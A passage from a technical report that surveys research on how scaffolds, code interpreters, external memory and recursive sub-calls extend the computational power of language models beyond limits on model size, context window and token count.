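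The model can imitate a Turing machine by using the queue to store the tape. Each symbol in the queue records the content of one tape cell, the machine's state if the head is at that cell, and a marker that helps to move the head. The model needs to read only two neighbouring symbols at a time, and its reply replaces the left one, taking the right one into account.

A rule can therefore move the head left by copying the state from the right-hand symbol to the left-hand one. On a string of n symbols, the move takes 2n steps, including those needed to rotate the string back to its starting position.

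Moving the head right is much harder, because no rule can pass information directly to the right. Instead, the rules send a fast marker and a slow marker leftwards around the circle until one of them reaches the cell to the right of the head. Schuurmans and colleagues compare the markers to the second and minute hands of a clock. For a string of n symbols, a move right takes n(n−1)<sup>2</sup> + 3n steps. With 1,000 symbols, that is about 998 million steps, compared with 2,000 for a move left.

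For the same 15-state machine, this method produces 2,027 rules that use 262 different symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues put the rules into a system prompt, a block of instructions that the software puts before the input on every call. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on each rule with all randomness switched off. After some experimentation, they found a single system prompt that got the model to apply all 2,027 rules correctly.

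Of these rules, 2,011 add one symbol to the string. Every step also deletes one symbol, so these rules keep the string the same length. A Turing machine whose tape is no longer than its input is called a linear bounded automaton, so its memory grows linearly with the input's length. It is not universal, because some problems that an ordinary Turing machine can solve need more tape.

The other 16 rules add two symbols. They apply when the head reaches the marker at the end of the tape. The model replaces this marker with a blank cell followed by a new end marker, which makes the string one symbol longer. By repeating this whenever it runs out of room, the system can get as much tape as it needs, and that makes it universal. (In the experiment, each symbol consisted of two of the model's tokens, so its replies contained two or four tokens.)

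Banning the two-symbol replies would stop the store from growing during a run, but an operator could still add a million blanks to the input before starting. The 2,011 remaining rules could then carry out any computation that fits in that space. A fixed-size store restricts the system only if someone also limits that size.

Schuurmans and colleagues describe the model as "unaided", which is true in the sense that the software no longer searches the model's replies for commands. But the software still has to store the string, supply the rules with every call and put each reply in the right place. The system still needs a scaffold to become universal, though their result shows how little that scaffold has to do.

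### What different context managers allow

Cui and colleagues compare several ways of handling text that doesn't fit in the context window, while keeping the transformer, its window and its precision the same. They consider only simple context managers, which can add text to a string, remove it or shift it, but can't run programs. The comparison needs this restriction because a manager that can run Python makes the system universal with any transformer.

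When the window is nearly full, a manager that summarizes prompts the model for a summary, deletes the text it covers and brings in more of the input. A Turing machine can simulate this by reading the input once from left to right, storing only the current window and the working space for one forward pass. Neither grows with the input, so the machine needs only constant space and is equivalent to a finite automaton. A model with this manager therefore can't check whether arbitrarily long strings are palindromes or verify additions of arbitrarily long binary numbers.

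Coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI have commands that replace earlier conversation with a summary, but they also let the model edit files, so the constant-space bound does not apply to these tools as a whole. It also does not apply to a system that has no code editor but saves every summary to a growing file that the model can read and revise.

A manager that appends uses the text as the queue described above and adds exactly one symbol per step. A Turing machine can imitate this system with n cells for an input of n tokens, plus a fixed amount of working space, so the system has at most linear space. It can also use all of that space. Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer with a window of two tokens can implement any rule that turns a pair of symbols into one, and Schuurmans and colleagues had already shown that such rules can imitate any linear-space machine.

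| Context manager | What it keeps outside the window | Power of the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarizes old text | Only input that the model has not read yet | At most constant space, like a finite automaton |
| Appends one symbol and deletes one | A string of fixed length | Linear space |
| Appends one or two symbols and deletes one | A string that can grow | Universal |
| Gives the model read-write memory | A store that can grow | Universal |

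The last two rows describe what a system can do with a suitable model and prompts. A poorly chosen model may accomplish nothing, even with unlimited storage. But the limits in the first two rows hold for every model with a fixed window and precision, so someone could rule out universality for a system with either of those managers without examining the model.

### A test for individual tools

Someone judging a real system will usually have a list of tools rather than a neatly defined context manager. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two theorems that help in this case.

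The first covers tools with finite sets of states, commands and responses. The tool must also process the input like a finite automaton, one symbol at a time. If the tool has |M| states and the original model has S, a larger model with about S × |M| states could do without the tool by tracking the tool's state itself. This takes about log<sub>2</sub>|M| extra bits of memory. The combined system of model and tool is therefore still a finite automaton.

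Suppose a tool stores one bit that records whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. The model can read the bit or flip it. A model with twice as many states could do the same without the tool.

In the second theorem, the tool is a tape that can grow without limit. It does no calculation and offers only four kinds of command: read the current cell, write a symbol there, move left and move right. For any Turing machine with |Q| states and |Γ| tape symbols, a controller with roughly |Q| × |Γ| states can use this tape to compute whatever the machine computes. The controller reads a symbol, looks up the machine's rule, writes the new symbol and moves left or right.

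Zubić and colleagues illustrate the difference with the task of deciding whether two n-bit strings, given one after the other, are equal. Without a tool, the model needs at least 2<sup>n</sup> states. If it had fewer, two different first strings, u and v, would leave it in the same state. It would then give the same answer for u followed by u as for v followed by u, although only the first pair matches.

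If the example model reads two files one after the other, it cannot compare files larger than its own memory of about 208 kilobytes, whatever its weights. With the tape, one small controller can compare strings of any length. It marks the first unmarked bit of the first string and compares it with the first unmarked bit of the second. It then marks that bit too and goes back for the next pair.

Zubić and colleagues prove their results for recurrent models, which carry a fixed amount of internal state from one token to the next, and leave transformers to future work. But the argument for treating a finite tool as part of the model requires only that the model have finitely many states, so it also applies to a transformer with a fixed context window and fixed precision.

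Real disks are finite, so the first theorem covers them too, and the number of bits the memory adds is what matters in practice. A form with 1 kilobyte of fields adds 8,000 bits to the example model's 1.66 million, or about half a percent. A one-terabyte disk adds 8×10<sup>12</sup> bits, nearly five million times what the model has alone.

The table applies the same reasoning to some common kinds of storage. It assumes that the tools only store and return text.

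| Storage | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| A fixed collection of documents that the model can search but not change | Information, but no working memory |
| A log that the model writes to and can never read | No working memory |
| A form with a fixed number of fields | As many bits as the fields can hold |
| A growing log that the model can add to and read back in order | Enough for universality |
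| A growing file that the model can read and edit | Enough for universality |

An append-only log is useful for auditing, but it doesn't limit what the system can compute if the scaffold records how far the model has read. The model can't change earlier entries, but it can use the log as a queue by reading the next entry and adding a new one at the end. Entries it has already read stay in the log without affecting the computation.

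Zubić and colleagues do not classify intermediate cases, such as a stack, from which the model can read only the most recently added item. A single stack lets the model check whether brackets balance in formulas of any length, but not compare two strings of any length, because the first string comes off the stack in reverse order.

A judge has to check what a tool can compute as well as what it can store. A tool that stores a single bit could still be extraordinarily powerful if that bit recorded whether a given program halts, so the first theorem requires the tool to have a finite list of commands and to process its input like a finite automaton. A service that keeps no data between requests may still do a large amount of computation before it responds, as an interpreter does when it runs a program the model has sent.

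The theorems also give no bound on time. Zubić and colleagues stress that the tape moves working memory out of the model without eliminating it. Limiting both the number of tape cells and the model's own memory therefore still limits total memory.

### Whether the model is only a lookup table

In Schuurmans's 2023 system, the language model only chooses between two strings depending on whether a symbol is 0 or 1. A table with 29 entries could do this faster, with almost no compute and no errors. One could therefore argue that the system's computational power comes entirely from the memory and the loop, and that we learn nothing about language models from the result.

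The software in that system could even have taken over the choice. Suppose the dictionary stored the two possible results for state A under the names A0 and A1. The software could insert the symbol under the head into the name and then fetch the matching result, using the same kind of substitution it already performs. The model would then only need to copy its prompt. Copying wouldn't be enough in the 2024 system, where a model that only copied the first symbol would rotate the string forever. But there, too, the model only applies a finite list of rules, all in its prompt.

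Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) further support the objection in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They report that even untrained language models with random weights can perform universal computation when software repeatedly feeds their output back to them, as Schuurmans and colleagues conjectured in 2024. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program, meaning that people can more easily find a prompt that produces the computation they want.

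The objection is right that universality is no sign of intelligence. If an untrained model can be universal, we can't infer from a system's Turing-completeness that it can plan, write software or do anything else that would concern a regulator. Schuurmans wrote every prompt in the 2023 experiment himself, so the experiment doesn't show that Flan-U-PaLM could devise an algorithm.

But something that a small table could replace can still be part of a universal computer, since the control unit of every Turing machine is such a table.

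The objection makes the problem worse for someone who wants to limit computation, because a cap on the model prevents less when the model contributes less. To stop Schuurmans's system by restricting only the model, a developer would have to make the model too weak to apply 29 simple rules, which would make it useless as a product. If a short program can replace the model, a limit on the model alone doesn't restrict the part that makes the system universal.

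Schuurmans controlled only the prompts and the storage, as an ordinary customer of an AI company can, and did not change the model's weights. A developer that limits a model's size, context window and reply length therefore does not limit the kind of computation its customers' systems can perform.

A language model can also write new instructions, which a fixed table cannot do. Schuurmans's software stores whatever text the model assigns to `op`, and that text becomes the next prompt. In his experiment, the model only selected prompts he had written in advance, so it remains untested whether the model could write a useful program for itself this way.

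## Check whether the model can run code

Many deployed systems include a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, commonly in Python, and returns their output. In Schuurmans's systems, the language model had to take part in every step of the computation. With an interpreter, a model can write one short program and leave billions of steps to an ordinary processor.

### Universal whatever the model is

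Cui and colleagues note that if a context manager can run Python, the whole system is universal regardless of the transformer inside it, because the manager could run the right program without ever calling the model.

In most products, the scaffold runs only the programs that the model writes, so the model must be able to output a working program. This takes very little ability. If a user has saved a program in a file called job.py, the model only has to copy the line `exec(open("job.py").read())` from its prompt. The system can then run any algorithm the user puts in the file, within the limits of the machine's memory.

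Universality here is therefore a property of the interpreter, and the model contributes the program. People who already have the right program can run it without a language model, but most users start with only a problem. The model then has to choose a method, write the code and work out what to do when the output is wrong.

Models differ enormously in how well they do this. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, gave three models a Python interpreter and tested them on SymBench, a collection of puzzles in mathematics, logic, ordering, optimization and search. Qwen3-8B scored 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 36.2% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct 10.3%. All three systems are universal, and all three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a cap on size would treat them almost identically. The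 best model abandoned a failed approach and tried another in 44% of its replies, compared with 9% and 7% for the others. (The three models also differ in how well they reason in text, so the scores don't measure skill at programming alone.)

### One minute on one processor core

Suppose the example model writes a 200-token program, and the interpreter runs it for 60 seconds on one processor core that performs 10<sup>9</sup> simple operations a second. The program performs 6×10<sup>10</sup> operations, which is less than a third of the 2×10<sup>11</sup> FLOP the model uses to generate one token.

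A forward pass does most of its arithmetic in parallel, with billions of multiplications in each layer that don't depend on one another. The processor core does its operations one after another, so each can use the result of the one before. At one step per token, the 10,000-token cap limits the model to 10,000 sequential steps, while the program takes six million times as many.

This comparison somewhat overstates the interpreter's advantage, because a forward pass through 100 layers can do more than one step, and Python uses many machine operations for each simple instruction. Even if correcting for each of these reduces the gap by a factor of 100, the program still takes 600 times as many steps as the cap allows.

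The table shows how different limits would count this one call.

| Unit of the limit | Writing the program | Running the program | Does the limit restrict the run? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 10<sup>11</sup> | None | No |
| Generated tokens | 200 | None | No |
| Context window | 200 tokens | Only the printed output | No |
| Tool calls | None | 1 | Only by counting it once, however long it lasts |
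| FLOP | 4×10<sup>13</sup> | At most 6×10<sup>10</sup> | Hardly, since it adds 0.15% |
| Sequential steps | 200 | 6×10<sup>10</sup> | Yes |
| Seconds | 2 | 60 | Yes, if the clock keeps running during tool calls |
| Working memory | At most 208 kilobytes | Whatever the program uses | Yes, if the limit includes the interpreter |

Limits on size and text don't count the interpreter's work. A FLOP limit does in principle, although a strict count of operations on real numbers would leave out a program that uses only whole numbers. In practice, a FLOP limit low enough to stop a long search on one core would also stop the model from writing a paragraph. The compute for one token would run the core for 200 seconds, and the compute for 10,000 tokens would run it for 23 days.

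Anyone restricting the interpreter therefore has to limit its running time and memory directly, as operators of shared computers have long done. FLOP becomes a useful unit again if the program can call a language model or use the kind of chips that run one.

### What a tool adds in theory

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, try to prove that a tool makes a model more capable. They describe a model by its support, which is the set of complete outputs y that it can produce for a prompt x with a probability above zero:

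supp(p) = {y : p(y|x) > 0}.

For a model that uses tools, y includes the tools' results. This definition alone distinguishes very little, because a language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability. Lin and Xu therefore use the *empirical* support, supp<sub>ε</sub>(p), which contains only outputs with probability at least ε.

Lin and Xu start from a theorem by Wu and colleagues about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. In a text-only system, this training can make an output more or less likely, but it can't add an output that had zero probability before. Lin and Xu argue that tools remove this restriction. In their first theorem, they state that for some ε and some family of problems, the text model's empirical support is a strict subset of the empirical support of the same model with a tool.

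The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary device that answers each new question with m random bits and repeats the same answer whenever it gets the same question again. Suppose a problem requires the oracle's answer to x. The model with the tool asks the oracle. The model without it can only guess, and it guesses correctly with probability 2<sup>−m</sup>. For an output y\* that contains the right answer,

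q<sub>text</sub>(y\*|x) = p<sub>tool</sub>(y\*|x) × 2<sup>−m</sup>.

If m is 256 and the model with the tool produces y\* half the time, the text model produces it with a probability of about 4×10<sup>−78</sup>. For any ε between these two probabilities, y\* is in the empirical support of the model with the tool but not in that of the text model.

This works for a random oracle, but no interpreter contains one. A real program follows a definite procedure, which a model could in principle carry out in its chain of thought. Lin and Xu mention cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256 as the practical counterpart of the oracle, but SHA-256 consists of simple operations on 32-bit numbers. A text model would need many tokens and perfect accuracy to compute a hash, but it wouldn't have to guess. The first theorem therefore fits an interpreter less well than it fits a tool that supplies information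 the model doesn't have, such as a search engine.

The other half of the proof also has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that the tool takes nothing away, because a model can always choose not to use it and so can still write anything the text model could. This shows that the probability of each text output stays above zero, but not above ε. A model that has learned to solve problems with code may now write a particular solution in prose so rarely that its probability falls below ε.

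### Token budgets

Lin and Xu's second argument is more relevant to compute limits. It concerns what a model can do within a budget of B tokens, which counts the prompt, everything the model writes and everything that passes to and from the tools. Lin and Xu group outputs by the algorithm each one carries out. An algorithm is in a model's *feasible support* if the model has a nonzero probability of producing an output that carries it out within the budget.

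A Python loop of a few dozen tokens can check every number from 1 to 10 million, and the program stays almost the same length when the range grows. A text model that works through the numbers individually needs at least one token for each, a thousand times the example model's cap. Lin and Xu make similar comparisons for systems of linear equations, sequences in which each term depends on earlier ones, and searches through networks. From these they conclude that, for any budget B, the model with the interpreter can use an algorithm that the text model can't once the problem is large enough.

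These examples support the argument only if the problem takes little text to state but a lot of computation to solve, or if the data is already in a file. A single library call can solve 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, but the equations have a million coefficients. Putting those in the prompt would fill the example model's window ten times over before the program runs. The same problem arises with a network whose connections the prompt has to list.

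The theorem also compares algorithms, not problems. A text model can't add the numbers from 1 to 10 million one at a time within its cap, but it can get the answer in one line with the formula n(n+1)/2. When an algorithm exceeds the cap, a shorter one may solve the same problem, although for many problems nobody knows of one.

Requiring only a probability above zero is a very weak condition. A model that writes almost random text has some tiny chance of writing the correct program, so the program is in its feasible support as soon as someone connects an interpreter. The theorem therefore has the same weakness as the statement that a system with Python is universal, since neither shows how often the model will succeed. Cui and colleagues ask theorists to state both a resource budget and whether a model can learn the solution, but Lin and Xu's theorem gives only the resource budget.

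Like a token cap, its budget also leaves out the interpreter's running time, so a program that would run for longer than the age of the universe still counts as feasible.

### Eight attempts against 256

Lin and Xu tested their claims on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 10,000 competition problems with access to a Python interpreter, then compared it with Qwen3-8B working only in text. Both could write up to 16,384 tokens per reply. They tested both on 30 problems from each of the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, and on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection.

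Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts gives the correct answer. Each cell shows pass@k as a percentage, with the result for code before the result for text.

| Attempts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH-512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78.3 / 63.3 | 68.4 / 51.8 | 51.3 / 35.9 |
| 8 | 88.3 / 80.5 | 87.9 / 72.6 | 68.7 / 51.5 |
| 256 | 96.7 / 90.0 | 96.7 / 86.7 | 82.0 / 68.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the model with code solved as many problems in eight attempts as the text model did in 256. With 256 attempts each, the model with code solved 420 problems and the text model solved 350. The problems that only the model with code solved made up 15.4% of the set, and those that only the text model solved made up 1.8%. The AIME results at 256 attempts reflect differences of only two and three problems.

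The model with code had extra reinforcement learning, while Lin and Xu label the text model in this comparison only as Qwen3-8B. A difference in training could therefore explain part of the gap on the first attempt. It is a less convincing explanation at 256 attempts, because earlier studies found that reinforcement learning in text often improves a model's first attempt without increasing the number of problems it can solve at all.

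An interpreter can also help with problems that aren't mostly calculation. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (abstract, with no use for computation) to 5 (a direct application of a textbook algorithm). Code helped most on the most algorithmic problems, but it still added about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts in the groups rated 2.5 or lower.

One of their examples asks for how many pairs of whole numbers m and n, both up to 100, a certain polygon with m sides of one length and n sides of another fits inside a given circle. The model first turned the geometry into an equation with one unknown. It couldn't solve the equation by hand, so it wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs for a solution and counted 940 that had one. Testing the pairs without code, at one token each, would alone have used up the example model's cap.

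### Smaller models with an interpreter

Letting a language model hand its calculations to other software goes back to program-aided language models (2022) and Toolformer (2023). More recent studies have tested how far a code interpreter can make up for a smaller model or a shorter reply.

In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write one short plan and then do the rest of its reasoning in code. It averaged 78.1% on five sets of competition problems with a budget of 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a text model with 235 billion parameters, averaged 75.2%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 4 and 5 points either way, so the result is better read as a tie.

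A tie is enough to weaken a limit on model size. A cap of 10 billion parameters would forbid the larger model but permit the smaller one, which does as well on these problems once it has an interpreter. The smaller model's result isn't due to the interpreter alone, however. It scored 65.0% in text at the start, then learned from 12,200 worked solutions by a 27-billion-parameter model and from reinforcement learning. The study also didn't give the larger model an interpreter, which might have restored its lead.

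*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 12 models on 329 problems. Each problem asks for an object that satisfies a list of conditions, such as a schedule or a network without triangles, or for a statement that no such object exists. A program checks every answer. The models worked first without tools and then with Python and general-purpose solvers, programs that search for a solution to a set of logical conditions or prove that there is none.

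| Model | Correct without tools | Correct with tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 31.9% |

Flash-Lite, the cheaper of the two Google models, scored about 10 points higher with tools than Pro did without them. Tools raised scores by an average of 28 points for the six models that Pati and colleagues treat as the frontier group, and by about 20 points across all 12 models.

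Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most from tools. Without them, it judged correctly whether a solution existed in 72% of cases but produced a valid answer in only 18.5%. It could often tell that a solution existed but not construct one. The tools took over the construction, which is mostly search, and solvers do that well. Pati and colleagues also ran this model without extended reasoning, so part of its gain makes up for reasoning it didn't write out. Llama's result with tools is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "no solution" would score 30.7%.

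Python can express any algorithm with or without the solvers, but a model that has them can use decades of work on search algorithms by writing a few lines of code. Anyone assessing such a system should therefore check which libraries the interpreter includes, as well as whether the model has an interpreter.

Pati and colleagues allowed up to eight rounds of tool use per problem. When they rescored the recorded runs as if each had ended after four rounds, accuracy fell by as much as 37 points. A limit on rounds can therefore reduce what the system achieves, although models that knew they had only four might have used them better. Even with this limit, each program can still run for as long as the interpreter allows.

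Code also shortens replies. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use Python and compared it with two text models on three sets of competition problems.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average tokens per reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7B model with code | 34.4% | 1,726 |
| Qwen3-8B in text, cut off at 10,000 tokens | 33.0% | 9,705 |
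| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in text | 44.7% | 13,831 |

The best of the three models is a text model, so an interpreter doesn't always make up for less reasoning. But a cap of 10,000 tokens would cut off many of that model's replies and hardly affect the model with code. A token cap restricts systems that reason in text much more than systems that compute the same thing with programs, so developers who face a cap have a reason to switch to programs.

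### When code does not help

Giving a model an interpreter and telling it to use Python can make its answers worse. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 65.0% to 62.6%, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model's fell from 32.2% to 29.8%. On an easier version of Pati and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 82.7% to 71.8% when it had tools.

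Bai and colleagues told an untrained model that it could write Python, and with many attempts per problem it solved more problems than it did in text. This seems to be the opposite of what Hwang and colleagues found, but the two findings are compatible because Hwang and colleagues averaged over attempts, while Bai and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. An interpreter can let a model occasionally solve problems it couldn't solve in text, while making it less reliable on problems it could.

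Models that reason at length in text may use code without gaining much from it. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on five sets of mathematics problems. The text version averaged 77.5%, and a version that another group had trained to use tools averaged 76.6%. According to the paper, models often waste effort by finishing a calculation in text before they write any code, and by rechecking the interpreter's results in text. In one of the paper's own models, 68% of the code only verified results the model had already reached.

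To break these habits, Li and colleagues inserted hints by hand into solutions to 30 problems and trained the model on them. The model then used about 30% fewer tokens, while its average accuracy barely changed, at 77.8%. The interpreter reduced the amount of text this model wrote without making it noticeably more capable. When Lin and Xu rewarded earlier use of code, code runs per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed the same.

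The benefit of running code also depends on the kind of problem. Bai and colleagues found clear gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but very little in geometry, where the hard part is setting the problem up correctly. *From Proof to Program* (2025) looked for competition problems in which Python is useful but can't provide the whole solution. A language model acting as judge put 1,448 of 2,569 Omni-MATH problems in this group. For these, a faster processor or a longer time limit would not be enough, because the model still has to reason about the program's output.

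Running a program also doesn't show whether it answers the right question. Bai and colleagues examined 960 replies to AIME problems. All the code had run without an error in 36% of the incorrect replies, while at least one piece of code had failed in 39% of the correct ones. They suggest that an error message makes the model revise its work, while an error-free run of a badly conceived program encourages it to stop.

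Removing the code interpreter may not show what a model can do alone. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a model that had learned to solve problems only with tools, then had to work without them. It kept writing programs, made up their output, reasoned from the invented results and eventually repeated itself. Bai and colleagues saw a large drop in performance when they stopped executing their trained model's code. A test without tools can therefore make such a model look much weaker than the system its users will have, and weaker than the same network might be without tools if it were trained differently.

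## Check whether the model can call other models

Ordinary code can search, sort and calculate, but it is bad at judging what a sentence means. A program that can call a language model can apply the model's judgement to every line of a document. A sub-call is a call that the system makes during a task to another copy of the model or to a different model. Each sub-call has its own context window, so a system can work through far more text than fits in any one window. Coding tools such as Claude Code already let a model start sub-agents that work in separate contexts.

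### Call and return

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) defines the simplest system of this kind, called a recursive model. To make a call, the language model writes a question between two special markers. The scaffold then pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only the question. To return, the model writes an answer between two other markers. The scaffold then deletes the current context and adds the answer to the one the call came from. The model can also make calls from a new context, so the paused contexts form a stack with the active one on top. The run ends when the model returns from the first context.

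One of their puzzles is about scientists deciding whether to join a project. Its conditions require that Alice and Carol either both join or both stay out, and also that exactly one of them joins. This is impossible, and a recursive model can find that out as follows. (Every context in this experiment also shows the original puzzle.)

1. In the first context, the model supposes that Alice joins and makes a call to check this.
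2. In the second context, it adds that Carol joins and makes another call.
3. In the third context, it finds that both have joined, which the puzzle forbids, and returns "No".
4. Back in the second context, it supposes that Carol stays out, finds that this breaks the other condition, and returns "No".
5. The first context now records that the answer for Alice joining is "No", without any of the work behind it. The model supposes that Alice stays out, and this fails in the same way.

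Yang and colleagues measure two kinds of space. *Local space* is the length of the longest context in the stack, and *global space* is the total length of all the contexts. Only the active context has to fit in the model's window, since the scaffold can keep the paused ones on disk. If the example system has a stack of 50 contexts of 20,000 tokens each, its local space is a fifth of the window and its global space is ten times the window. A cap on the context window therefore limits only local space.

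### Exponential time in a small context

The main theorem in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* concerns how much a system can compute when only its local space has a limit. Write RM(S, D, T) for the problems that a recursive model can solve with local space S, a stack at most D contexts deep, and T generated tokens in total. For any S(n) that is at least the input length n,

TIME(2<sup>O(S(n))</sup>) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞).

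The O( ) hides constant factors, and ∞ means there is no limit. In words, contexts of about S tokens are enough for any problem a Turing machine can solve in time exponential in S.

The proof shows how to follow a Turing machine without storing its tape. Whenever the model needs a fact about the machine, it makes a call to work that fact out from the previous step. It uses four kinds of question:

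- What state is the machine in at step t? Find its state and the symbol it read at step t−1, then look up the rule.
- Where is the head at step t? Find where it was at step t−1 and add the move that the rule prescribes.
- What is in cell p at step t? Find where the head was at step t−1. If it was somewhere else, the cell hasn't changed, so ask what was in it at step t−1. If it was at p, look up what the machine wrote.
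- What symbol is under the head at step t? Find where the head is, then find what is in that cell.

At step 0, the model can read the answers off the input.

Each context holds the input, a step number, perhaps a cell number, and a few short answers. For a run of a trillion steps, a step number needs only 40 binary digits, so with an input of 1,000 tokens, contexts only somewhat longer than 1,000 tokens would be enough. Merrill and Sabharwal's chain of thought needs a window of about a trillion tokens for the same run because it records every step.

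The saving in local space requires far more storage elsewhere. A question about step t leads to a question about step t−1, and so on back to the start, so the stack can hold as many paused contexts as the run has steps. For a trillion steps and an input of 1,000 tokens, those contexts would hold about 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, or roughly two petabytes.

The number of calls is much worse, because the scaffold deletes a context's work when the model returns from it, so the model has to answer the same questions repeatedly. Yang and colleagues' bound on the number of calls grows as 4<sup>T</sup> for a run of T steps, or about 10<sup>60</sup> for 100 steps. Since T can itself be exponential in S, the total number of tokens can be doubly exponential in S. With a budget of ten million tokens, the construction wouldn't get through 20 steps of the machine.

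Yang and colleagues point out that the scaffold could save each answer in external storage and reuse it (memoization). This brings the total down to exponential in S. But it also gives the system a read-write memory outside the model, which can make a system universal without any recursion if the prompts are suitable.

### What depth adds

Without recursion, every token the model generates takes up space in the context window, so Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds for chain of thought apply, with S as the number of tokens.

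Summarization makes better use of the same window because the scaffold can erase old work. A system that works in a single context can then solve every problem that a Turing machine can solve with S cells of tape. No other single-context method can do better. Whatever the method deletes, compresses or rearranges, it never holds more than about S tokens at once, so a Turing machine with about S cells can store everything the method stores and imitate it. (Cui and colleagues' constant-space bound on summarization doesn't contradict this, because they fix the window, while here it grows with the input.)

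The same argument applies to a recursive model whose stack has a fixed maximum depth. Ten contexts of S tokens hold 10S tokens, only a constant factor more than one context. Recursion adds computational power beyond summarization only if the depth can grow with the size of the problem.

| Recursion | What a context of S tokens is enough for | Problems solvable if S is polynomial in n |
| --- | --- | --- |
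| None | At least S steps, at most about S<sup>2</sup> | P |
| Fixed depth, or summarization in one context | S cells of memory | PSPACE (polynomial memory) |
| Unlimited depth | Time exponential in S | EXPTIME (exponential time) |

Complexity theorists have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P. Most of them believe that PSPACE lies strictly between the two, but nobody has proved it.

A more elaborate scaffold doesn't raise the limit on what the system can solve. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, the scaffold can be any program that uses several models and tools and can start new runs of itself. If each run stores at most L symbols, the whole system can still solve only problems that take at most exponential time in L, provided the models and tools themselves don't use more time or memory than that.

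If the window and the storage available to each run are both fixed, sub-calls alone can't make the system universal. A file that grows during the task breaks that condition. The distinction between sub-calls and storage matters less in practice, because a time exponential in 100,000 tokens is far longer than any physical computer could run.

The theorem also requires the whole input to fit in every context. Recursion doesn't shorten the text that has to be read, so if the answer is somewhere in an archive of ten million tokens, some call still has to receive the part that contains it.

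### Training a model to use separate contexts

Yang and colleagues tested recursion on Go, using a 4×4 board. They trained three small transformers, each with 3.2 million parameters, to reproduce the search an exact solver uses to decide which player can force a win. All three learned from the same searches, laid out differently. The first wrote the whole search as one transcript. The second also worked in one context but erased finished parts and kept their results. The third was a recursive model.

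| Layout | Longest active context, in tokens | Searches reproduced | Reproduced when longer than in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One transcript | 16,356 | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| One context with erasing | 595 | 71.0% | 5.6% |
| Separate contexts | 54 | 91.8% | 38.5% |

In these tests, the model had to predict every token correctly, given the correct text before it. The differences were much smaller when the models ran on their own and only had to name the winner, with scores of 96.9%, 96.5% and 99.2%. Yang and colleagues put less weight on this result, because a model can often guess a yes-or-no answer from an invalid search.

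The recursive model had by far the smallest active context, but on the longer searches it wrote 42% more tokens than the single transcript contained. Its traces averaged 9,876 tokens spread over 316 contexts, compared with 6,956 tokens for the single transcript. The recursive layout would therefore make it easier to stay under a cap on the context window but harder to stay under a cap on total tokens.

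They also fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to solve logic puzzles like the one about Alice and Carol. It scored 98% on easy puzzles, 95% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-235B, which is nearly 80 times larger, scored 88.0%, 64.8% and 51.4%. This comparison can't show how much recursion helped, because the small model was trained on these puzzles while the large one was only prompted.

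A follow-up paper, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), examines why separate contexts help. It finds that a model trained on full transcripts catches up with a recursive one if it has enough examples and the test problems resemble the training problems. It also proves that a transformer reading the full transcript can imitate the recursive model with a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters.

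On problems longer than those in training, the transcript model failed while the recursive model stayed accurate. The paper's explanation is that the transcript contains misleading shortcuts. Suppose the result of an inner step happens to equal the final answer in every training example. A model that can see the inner step may learn to copy its result, and will then give wrong answers when the two differ. A recursive model can't learn this shortcut if the inner step is in a context it doesn't see.

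A cap on the context window may not keep a system weak, because showing a model less text at a time can make the system better at long problems if the scaffold divides the work sensibly.

### A prompt held as a variable

A recursive model still has to fit the input into every context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, avoid this by keeping the input out of the model's window altogether. Their system combines sub-calls with a code interpreter and works like this:

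1. The scaffold starts a Python session, stores the user's entire prompt in a variable, and adds a function that sends text to a language model and returns the reply.
2. It tells the main model, known as the root, how long the prompt is and how to get at it, and may show a short piece of the beginning.
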